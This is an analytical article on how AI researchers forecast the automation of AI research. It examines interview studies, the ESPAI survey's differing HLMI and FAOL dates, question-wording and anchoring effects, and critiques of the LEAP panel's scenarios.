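The participants' forecasts affected how they wanted to measure progress. The two extreme optimists favoured tests in which agents work alone, while the two pessimists insisted most on measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools. Each side preferred evidence that fits its own view of automation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar problem in the wider debate. People with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation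 may not be enough to get them to agree.

A small set of interviews about what happens after full automation helps explain the doubts about usefulness. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes how Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked the interviewees to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

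The researchers estimated that AI progress would become roughly two to 20 times as fast, far less than 900 times. Most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One thought that ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another expected 60 years of progress in three. They disagreed just as much about the details. One thought that experiments would go 5% faster without bugs, and others said two to five times faster. Some of that gap may come from the word "bug", which can mean just a coding error or can include a whole experiment designed to answer a misguided question.

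Forethought acknowledges that the five came from the interviewers' own networks and best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Even these researchers thought limited computing power would seriously slow progress. That answer came partly from the scenario, which multiplied the amount of thinking but left the growth of computing power unchanged. Some of the five objected that a company with so many digital workers would use them to get more computing power.

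### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in late summer 2025, about a year after Owen published his study. Seven of them worked at frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), and four had previously. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the remaining five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

The interviewers' opening question named no fixed period. They then asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems start 2027 doing research under human direction and end the year improving themselves faster than people can follow. They briefly described the scenario to anyone who didn't know it. The interviewers therefore brought up a specific and very early year, though according to the list of questions, they did so only after participants had given their own first expectations.

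Seventeen participants expected roughly the stages described earlier, from faster coding to full automation. One company researcher thought that a model that is really good at coding is already most of the way to doing AI research. Owen's participants also expected engineering to be automated first, but most of them predicted only better assistants, while many of Field's participants predicted a research loop without people. This difference doesn't show that opinion shifted between the two studies, because the participants were different people and Owen asked only about the next five years.

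Field and colleagues don't tabulate dates, but the company researcher who reasoned most explicitly gave enough detail to work one out. Using METR's measurements of task length, this researcher assumed that the length doubles every four months and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. Five doublings take 20 months, so AI would reach 40-hour tasks in the spring of 2027. The estimate is for tasks that AI completes only half of the time, so it is not a forecast that AI will reliably do a week's work by then.

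Others doubted that a trend like this would lead to AI that could match the labour of human AI researchers. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later article about the interviews, counts 21 participants who clearly addressed the question. Twelve expected progress from scaling, meaning larger models and more computing power, to continue to that point. The other nine did not, and the most common reason for scepticism was that AI may need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing).

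Much of this argument is about the difference between having ideas and carrying them out. Fifteen of the 25, both sceptics and optimists, made that distinction, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two of them said that AI can already produce large numbers of ideas, and that the difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience often can't recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so there is no set of correct answers to train on.

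A company researcher saw the same ability as a threshold that models were beginning to cross. The researcher said that until fairly recently models couldn't even rank their own answers, and that once they can do so well enough, research will no longer have to wait for people. Someone at another large technology company said they would change their mind if models got better at judging research ideas, including ideas from areas on which they hadn't trained. This is one of the few points in the interviews where a sceptic and a believer could both learn something from the same test result.

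The PhD student who doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. If the student is right about this, AI could speed up AI research a good deal without having groundbreaking ideas.

Participants also mentioned limits that have little to do with how capable AI is. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and training data in five. Some saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.

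### The gap between companies and universities

Most current employees of frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles, but one professor pictured automation as an enormous search through a model's settings and design choices, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work this way.

All the participants at frontier companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their companies encouraged this. Academics had often given the possibility only limited thought, and one said that most AI researchers don't think about it at all. Some of the academic scepticism in the interviews may therefore be a first reaction, whereas company staff have had years to refine their arguments. Those arguments may still be wrong, because people who discuss an idea mainly with believers can become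 too sure of it.

Participants offered several explanations for the gap. Company researchers pointed to their own experience. One said that people inside the labs remember critics' objections from two and four years ago and have watched them fail. Academics said that their culture treats criticism as a sign of competence, and that promises about AI had gone unmet for decades. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants noted that AI companies answer to investors and have good reason to exaggerate.

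Some company researchers also mentioned selection, meaning that strong believers in AI tend to leave universities for the companies. This weakens their own side's case. Outsiders would have a reason to move towards the company view if experience inside a lab made people more confident, but not if the confident people already felt that way before they joined.

The four participants who used to work at frontier companies disagreed with one another. They had seen the same kind of progress from the inside but no longer had an employer's interests to consider. Their mixed views are weak evidence against the idea that inside experience alone makes people confident, since four people are very few and those who leave may have had more doubts to begin with.

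This gap and the LEAP panel's finding that an expert's profession explained little of the disagreement could both be correct. LEAP put everyone from the AI industry in one group, and most of that group worked outside the leading AI companies, so a divide between those companies and everyone else would hardly show up. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there also consider an intelligence explosion far off, and that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications. Several participants with European perspectives were similarly sceptical. The real divide may be between Silicon Valley and the rest of the world, though a handful of remarks isn't enough to establish that.

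### Why the reasons count for more than the numbers

One researcher said that a failed experiment is hard to interpret when an unreliable agent ran it, a point worth considering even if nobody else agrees. Interviews are good for finding such reasons and showing which of them lead people to different forecasts, but they are much worse for showing how common a view is.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects like self-improving models. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. All of these routes favour people who are already interested in the subject. The team tried to correct for this by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, but a researcher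 who thinks self-improving AI is too far-fetched to discuss would probably have declined the invitation.

The counts also depend on who reads the transcripts. Field developed the theme categories and applied them alone, so no second reader's judgements could be compared with his. Anthropic's model Claude helped to classify each transcript for the charts that group participants by employer. The evidence that company staff see a clearer path than academics comes partly from these classifications.

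Such decisions can change how widely researchers seem to expect secrecy, as two of Field and colleagues' figures show. Their summary reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But in the count mentioned earlier, only ten out of 20 expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal. The figures may differ because the statement about the 17 is broader, and because the count of ten comes from a chart with a separate category for nuanced answers.

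## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

The latest ESPAI survey again produced two very different dates for what looks like the same event. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2042 for HLMI, which covers every task, but not until 2098 for FAOL, which covers every occupation.

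An interviewer who talks to 25 people can't tell whether a different question would have produced different answers, because 25 is too few to split into groups. ESPAI has enough respondents that it can word a question differently for different groups and compare their answers.

### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in every round, so the answers can be compared over time. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace and colleagues checked whether this had changed the results and found that authors from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the December 2024 round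 and received 2,052 answers. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years after 2016. It then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which ChatGPT launched. The forecast date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier in the same period.

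Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked for forecasts on 32 such tasks, including folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. The predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Respondents apparently revised their views of the distant future much more than those of the next decade.

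The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates also depends on the probability being considered. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, a difference of ten years. At 50% the difference was 69 years. So the wording matters less for estimating how early the milestone might arrive than for making a central estimate.

### What random assignment can show

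AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so it can test whether the wording changes their answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, so roughly 850 saw each of its two formats. With groups of that size, seniority, employer and general optimism about AI should all be nearly the same in both. If the answers still differ widely, the wording is the cause. Respondents aren't randomly assigned between separate surveys, such as ESPAI and LEAP, so differences in their results could also come from who answered.

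Each respondent sees only one format, so people can't notice a conflict between two of their own answers and revise them to agree. But this means AI Impacts can measure only the average effect of the wording, not how much it would have changed any particular researcher's answer.

The date and probability formats ask about the same milestone with the same definition, so any effect between randomly assigned groups must come from the format. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways. Random assignment shows that one or more of these differences move the answers by decades, but not which.

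### A date or a probability

Half of the people who answered the HLMI question gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). For most other milestones, the longest fixed-years period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an early round that AI Impacts has kept so the rounds remain comparable.

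In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the fixed-years group's reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. These forecasts contradict each other. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, it must have at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20. But when the fixed-years group was asked directly about 20 years, its average answer was below 50%.

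The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so a single ESPAI date is hard to take at face value. The shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 still looks real. Grace and colleagues point out that the combined forecast in 2022 put HLMI 37 years away, while in 2023 even the fixed-years format put it only 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives 2047. Using only one format would have given either 2040 or 2057. Either choice would have shifted the date by at least seven years, while the combined date moved only five years between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, after a year of news about AI.

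Nobody has established why the formats produce different answers, but one plausible explanation is that caution feels more extreme in one than in the other. A researcher with only a vague idea of when HLMI will arrive can be cautious in the fixed-years format by keeping all three probabilities low, perhaps 5%, 15% and 35%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the same researcher has to name the years when the chance reaches 50% and 90%, and a cautious answer is a very large number or "never", which may feel more extreme than a low percentage. Part of the gap may also come from extrapolation. If someone's last answer is 35% after 40 years, Grace and colleagues get that person's 50% date by extending the curve they fit to the answers.

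Respondents make mistakes in both formats. Some people who were asked for a number of years wrote a calendar year, such as 2033 instead of 10, and AI Impacts converted these answers. In the 2023 round, 196 people gave lower probabilities for longer periods, which is inconsistent because a milestone reached within ten years has also been reached within twenty. Seven of them also gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing a single total among the three periods. AI Impacts removed these answers. They suggest that some respondents misunderstood what they were estimating, and others may have misunderstood it without giving answers that were obviously wrong.

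LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050, later than ESPAI's 2042. LEAP's panellists gave years for fixed probabilities, the format that produces earlier dates in ESPAI, while ESPAI's 2042 combines answers from both formats. If the format has the same effect on LEAP's panel, it can't explain why LEAP's date is later, and the gap would be even wider if both dates came from the same format.

### Wording effects on other subjects

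Some changes in wording make no detectable difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked whether society should give more priority to AI safety research, and added an example to its definition of that research for some respondents. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions across 1,329 answers.

Wording had more effect on the answers about human extinction. One version asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the probability for the narrower question can't be higher. But the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one, and the averages were 19.4% and 16.2%. Chance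 alone would produce a difference in averages that large less than once in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 averages differed in the same direction.

Perhaps describing a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. If so, a researcher who has just read a story about how AI might automate research could give a higher probability than one who has read only the name of the milestone.

The broader question's median reached 10% in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio. That was double its 2023 median, but someone who compared it with the narrower question's 2023 median would find no change.

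Grace and colleagues also cite a far more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that researchers have seen this effect only once, to its knowledge, and that the lower estimates aren't necessarily more reliable. Both points are fair, and probabilities for research automation are also much higher than one in a million, which leaves less room for such an effect. The 17-year gap between the two formats is probably a better guide to how far wording can move a date.

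### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at "every task", while full automation of labor (FAOL) requires this for "all occupations". Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

If machines can do every task, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, so surgery can be automated. The same is true of every other occupation. It therefore seems that full automation of labor (FAOL) can't come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

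Reaching FAOL doesn't so clearly imply reaching HLMI, because people do many things that are nobody's occupation, and machines might master all paid work before they master those. The two milestones may therefore not be strictly equivalent, but only HLMI could reasonably come later. That makes the survey results even stranger, since respondents have put FAOL decades later in all four rounds.

The idea that a job is more than the tasks on a list can explain why people answer differently, but it doesn't make their answers consistent. A hospital doctor, for example, also has to notice which task needs doing, switch between tasks and take responsibility for the outcome. But noticing and switching are things that someone does, so they should count as tasks under the word "every". Responsibility is a better example of something beyond the tasks, since patients may want a human to be answerable,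 but the definitions exclude such advantages.

The more promising explanation is that people don't work through the definitions. They may picture a very capable computer program when they read "all tasks" and a world in which nobody has a job when they read "all occupations". After testing their questions by having people think aloud as they answered, Grace and colleagues came to suspect two misreadings. Respondents may consider physical work when they think about occupations but forget it for tasks. They may also take "full automation" to mean that employers have replaced their workers, although the question tells them to consider only what is feasible.

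The survey's other answers don't fit well with the idea that physical work explains the gap. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, a skilled physical job, in 17 years. That would be 2040, long before the FAOL date of 2116. Before the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Jobs in computing and mathematics came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If respondents thought physical work would delay full automation, plumbers and builders should have been among the most common answers.

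The idea that respondents are thinking about adoption is harder to test. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that they may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job, or expect someone somewhere to go on working. Since FAOL covers all occupations, a single protected profession would delay it indefinitely. A researcher who reads the question this way could believe that machines will be able to do everything by 2045 and still give a date in the next century. The FAOL date would then be mostly a forecast about laws and customs, and of little use for predicting when AI could automate research.

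### The instructions and the steps before the question

The HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such instruction, so respondents who fear a war or a collapse of research funding might give later dates for FAOL.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the main reason. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, reports that under the original method the chance of FAOL reached 20% in 2051. By then the chance of HLMI, assuming no disruption, was already above 50%. Suppose that the possibility of disruption were the only difference between the questions. Then

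chance of FAOL by 2051 ≥ chance of no disruption × chance of HLMI by 2051 without disruption.

If the overall chance of automation is 20%, and the chance assuming no disruption is at least 50%, then the chance of no disruption can be at most 40%. The average respondent would therefore have to see at least a 60% chance of something seriously disrupting science by 2051. That seems far too pessimistic to be a common view among people who expected rapid progress in their own field.

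The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would become automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just answered 2100 for that job can hardly answer 2050 for all occupations. Respondents who got the HLMI question didn't have to think of a hard-to-automate job first.

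The FAOL date may still be the better estimate, because someone who has considered the hardest cases may answer more accurately than someone who reacts to the phrase "every task". HLMI respondents may give early dates because they think of typical tasks and forget the difficult ones. AI Impacts could test how much the preparation matters by asking some respondents the FAOL question without it, and asking others to name the hardest task before they answer the HLMI question.

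Grace and colleagues also asked ESPAI respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. They then projected how long the rest would take at the same speed. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, the rest would take another 20. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But each respondent considered only one area, and AI would reach human-level performance at every task only when the slowest area did. The projection also leaves out any acceleration, which would shorten it.

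The same survey can give 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the year when machines will be able to replace human workers, depending on the questions used and the averaging method. AI Impacts gives equal prominence to the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 2047) and full automation of labor (FAOL, 2116), but the AI Impacts reanalysis found that other people report the HLMI date far more often. The reanalysis combined the two questions and also changed the averaging method, which gave a median of 2073.

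### What they expected for their own job

The occupation of AI researcher is the part of ESPAI closest to research automation. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave earlier dates for this occupation than respondents in 2016 did, but later dates for the other three, which were truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. Some respondents probably had their own profession in mind when they named computing and mathematics among the last fields to be automatable. They know how hard their work is, but they may also be reluctant to think a machine could do it.

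Respondents also skipped the AI researcher question most often. According to AI Impacts, 90% of those asked for the number of years until AI could do an AI researcher's job gave an answer, compared with an average of 96% for ordinary ESPAI questions. The difference is small, but it suggests that even specialists found this question harder to answer.

Respondents also gave dates for individual research tasks. In 2023, their combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. The forecast dates were 2035 for replicating a high-quality machine learning paper and 2042 for researching and writing one. If words like "occupation" lead people to give later dates, a survey about when AI will do research will get earlier answers by asking about papers than by asking about researchers.

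The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates also matters when someone uses a forecast for all human work to date the automation of research. Owen did this when he took 2044 from answers about HLMI. In principle, he could just as well have used the FAOL date, since machines that can do every job can do a researcher's job, and that would have moved his date into the next century.

### Who answers, and does the survey lean?

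Critics also object to how the survey covers risk. After AI Impacts released the 2023 results, many headlines in January 2024 focused on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey is slanted towards such risks. Some questions do rest on large assumptions. When AI Impacts asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, for example, it told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point.

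A survey's choice of topic can also affect what people seem to worry about. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write anything. In the 2024 ESPAI round, 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or more. The two results are compatible, since a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something else. But someone who saw only the first result would get a very different impression of the profession from someone who saw only the second.

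This objection is weaker against the questions about dates, which don't require respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. In the fixed-years format, a sceptic can give 0% for all three periods. The fixed-probabilities format is slightly leading, since it implies that the chance will reach 90% in some year, but respondents can write "never", and some did.

People who care about AI risk may also be more likely to take part. AI Impacts thinks this probably happens but has little effect. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered $50 for taking part after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate a lot. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of extinction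 risk was still 5%.

That is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5% figure. It tells us less about the dates, because the check concerned only the extinction questions. Other facts about the sample suggest that its dates may be somewhat later than those the field as a whole would give. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were less likely to take part. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, as Portfolio reports, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. If company researchers expect faster progress, as many did in the interviews by Field and colleagues, including more of them would make the dates earlier. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes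 that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Some critics have pointed out that fewer than a third of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 gave a date for FAOL, which can look as if the rest refused. AI Impacts explains that it showed most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents to keep the survey short. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page.

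The response rate is a more serious limitation. In 2023, 15% of the people with working email addresses took part. AI Impacts considers this normal for a survey of its size, citing a 2003 analysis by Hamilton in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 reached only 4%. But even with a normal response rate, the results can be biased if the people who ignore the invitation think differently from those who respond. The rate also seems to be falling. Portfolio gives 10% for 2024, compared with about 14% for 2023 when both figures count every address AI Impacts wrote to.

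AI Impacts also denies shaping the survey to please its funders. It says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias in the sample. This answers the charge of deliberate manipulation, but people can choose questions that reflect their own concerns without trying to please anyone. The stronger defence is that outsiders can check the work. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis of the 2023 round in advance, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so critics of the headline dates can calculate their own.

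## Does naming a five-year horizon pull the answers?

Owen asked his eight interviewees about the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute set LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at the end of 2030, about five years after panellists first read them. A short horizon makes a question easier to answer and lets outsiders check the answers without waiting decades.

But a short horizon can leave out what people expect later, and simple arithmetic shows how much information can be lost. A short horizon may also anchor people's estimates, a psychological effect that nobody seems to have measured for research automation.

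### What a five-year answer leaves out

Suppose an interviewer asks two experts, Ana and Ben, how likely it is that AI will be able to do a researcher's full job within five years. Both say 10%.

Ana thinks this requires a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. If the yearly chance is *p*, then (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.9, so *p* is about 2.1%. The chance of a breakthrough is 1 − 0.9² = 19% within ten years and reaches 50% after about 33 years.

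Ben thinks AI is improving steadily and will be able to automate research in about eight years. His forecast follows a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the arrival time has a bell-shaped distribution. A lognormal curve with a median of eight years and a 10% chance by year five gives a 73% chance by year ten.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Median |
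|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (constant yearly chance) | 10% | 19% | 34% | 65% | 33 years |
| Ben (lognormal curve) | 10% | 73% | 99% | almost 100% | 8 years |

Ana and Ben both answer 10% for five years, so they appear to agree if that is the only question asked. Their answers for ten years would differ by 54 percentage points. The 10% fits both curves, so an analyst who turns a five-year answer into a date has to assume the shape of the curve, and that assumption can affect the date more than the answer does.

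An open question about the next five years can lose even more information. A researcher who expects AI to take over her job in year six and one who expects it in year sixty can both truthfully say that it won't happen in the next five years. If the first researcher expects automation to be gradual, she would probably mention agents already doing much of her work in year five, and the interviewer would notice. If she expects it to be sudden, she might describe little change over the five years. One of Owen's pessimists thought that progress could accelerate suddenly once AI replaced researchers.

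Owen's eight participants gave similar forecasts, but they may have been as divided about the long run as ESPAI's respondents. A question about the years to 2029 wouldn't have shown that. This may not matter much to a government writing rules for the next five years, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know when AI will do research without people.

### Anchors, hints and options

The best-known experiment on anchoring comes from a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. The participants could see that the number had nothing to do with Africa, and paying them for accuracy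 didn't reduce the effect.

Respondents have a better reason to be influenced by a survey's horizon than by a random number, because someone chose the horizon. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this kind of influence in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. Among people given a scale whose highest option was "more than two and a half hours," 16% chose that option. Among those given a scale whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours," 38% reported watching more than that. People apparently assumed the middle of the scale described a typical viewer and placed themselves around it. A researcher who hears "in the next five years" may similarly assume the interviewer knows of a reason to expect something important by then.

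The way a question divides the possible outcomes can also affect the answer. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start by giving every option on a list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers move towards a third for each option when there are three, and towards a quarter when there are four. Splitting one option in two therefore tends to raise the total probability people give to its parts.

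Expertise reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, yet leading specialists in decision analysis still showed it. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found in 1987 that estate agents valued a house more highly when they had seen a higher asking price, even though they had toured the house. Research automation has never happened, so AI researchers have no comparable experience to draw on and may be more easily influenced when forecasting it than estate agents are when valuing houses.

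A five-year horizon can work as an anchor when respondents have to estimate a number of years, because they can start from five and adjust. If they have to estimate a probability, there is no obvious way to adjust from five years to a percentage. The horizon could still act as a hint, for example by making early automation seem like something that serious people expect.

### How to measure an anchor's pull

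Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced a simple measure of anchoring in 1995. One group considers a low anchor before giving an estimate, and another considers a high one. The anchoring index is

index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. In the United Nations experiment, the index was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and found an average index of about 0.5.

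Suppose we ask one group of researchers whether AI will be able to do their job within five years or later than that, and ask a second group the same question with 25 years instead of five. Both groups then estimate how many years it will take. If the median estimate is 9 years in the first group and 17 in the second, the index is (17 − 9) / (25 − 5) = 0.4.

This index doesn't show which anchor had more influence. Measuring that requires a third group that answers without an anchor, as in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. If this group's median were 15 years, the five-year anchor would have moved the median answer 6 of the 10 years from 15 to 5, an index of 0.6. The 25-year anchor would have moved it only 2 of the 10 years from 15 to 25, an index of 0.2.

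No study of research automation provides the numbers needed for this calculation. Owen gave all his interviewees the same five-year period, so there is no second group to compare. He also asked what would change in five years rather than how long a change would take. Any pull from the five-year horizon would therefore have changed how much automation the interviewees described, and the index can't measure that without a numerical scale.

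### ESPAI's five-year argument

ESPAI also mentions five years in its argument about an intelligence explosion, which the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), words as "less than 5 years". That period starts when AI does nearly all research and development, not when the survey is taken. Someone who expects that to happen in 2090 can still find the argument convincing, so the answers aren't forecasts of when automation will arrive.

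The phrase is also unlikely to have influenced the survey's main dates, because respondents reach the argument only after estimating when HLMI or full automation of labour will arrive. Those date questions either name no period or ask about 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. The questions about individual tasks come later, so the phrase could have influenced those answers.

The period could still affect how many people accept the argument, but an experiment would have to separate any psychological effect from the logical one. If AI Impacts replaced "less than 5 years" with "less than 30 years", the argument would be easier to accept, because anything that happens within five years also happens within thirty. More people should then agree, even if the wording had no psychological effect, because the claim is weaker. In the same part of the questionnaire, AI Impacts also asks how likely technological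 progress is to speed up dramatically, perhaps tenfold, within two years of HLMI and within thirty. Asking about both periods preserves much of the information that would be lost by asking about only one.

The answer options may affect responses more than the five-year horizon does. Respondents choose from five bands of about 20 percentage points each, with "About even chance (41-60%)" in the middle. The median answer has fallen in this band in several rounds. Researchers may be evenly split, but people with no firm opinion also tend to pick the middle of a scale. The argument is also only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect, so the result is weak evidence that a typical AI researcher sees an even chance of an intelligence explosion.

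Elsewhere in the questionnaire, AI Impacts gives example numbers that could act as anchors. The questions about halving the inputs to AI research use 75 and 20 as examples for the cost of computing, 50 and 20 for the number of researchers, and only 20 for data, funding and algorithms. If AI Impacts kept these examples in 2023, anchoring could help explain why respondents ranked the cost of computing first. But anchoring would also put the number of researchers second, and respondents ranked that near the bottom, so the examples can't explain the whole ranking.

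### How slow is LEAP's slow scenario?

The LEAP question about AI in 2030 describes three scenarios in detail. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student but rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major record label, and robots can load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one, though people don't have to be using it.

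In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in months or even days.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. None of the options has AI stagnating or improving only a little, and Bouchard thinks a well-designed question needs one that does. Without it, panellists may treat the slow scenario as the least they should expect. Bouchard puts the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's level by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000.

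To support this, Bouchard compared the dishwasher robots with other forecasts. Metaculus put a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about AI expected general-purpose household robots around 2035. These comparisons show that the slow scenario assumes more progress in robotics than a cautious minimum would, but they don't show exactly how much more. The Metaculus question includes many conditions that LEAP's scenario leaves out, and a robot that unloads some dishwashers slowly and with occasional help is not a general-purpose robot.

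The objection is weaker for software, which is closer to research automation. In a later LEAP wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI succeeds at only about half of eight-hour freelance jobs. The two sets of tasks differ, but a typical panellist seems to expect at least as much of AI in software as the slow scenario describes.

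A LEAP report author replied to Bouchard in the comments, speaking personally rather than for the institute. On this question, respondents choose the scenario that matches best, so a panellist who expects stagnation can choose the slow one, and the author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The institute had deliberately kept the question short and relied on other questions to cover more extreme outcomes. The author added that any description of slow progress will be controversial, and that some people had told the institute the slow scenario had already come true.

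Another commenter found that last claim hard to believe and proposed a different baseline, in which AI has not improved significantly since 2025. This would separate disagreement about how good AI is now from disagreement about how fast it will improve. The author agreed that views of current AI affect the answers and said the institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities. The institute was reluctant to make the survey longer because tired respondents also give worse answers.

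The "best match" instruction solves a logical problem by giving every possible future an option. But it doesn't address Bouchard's concern that reading three eventful scenarios might make panellists expect more progress. This could happen even to a panellist who understands the instruction perfectly.

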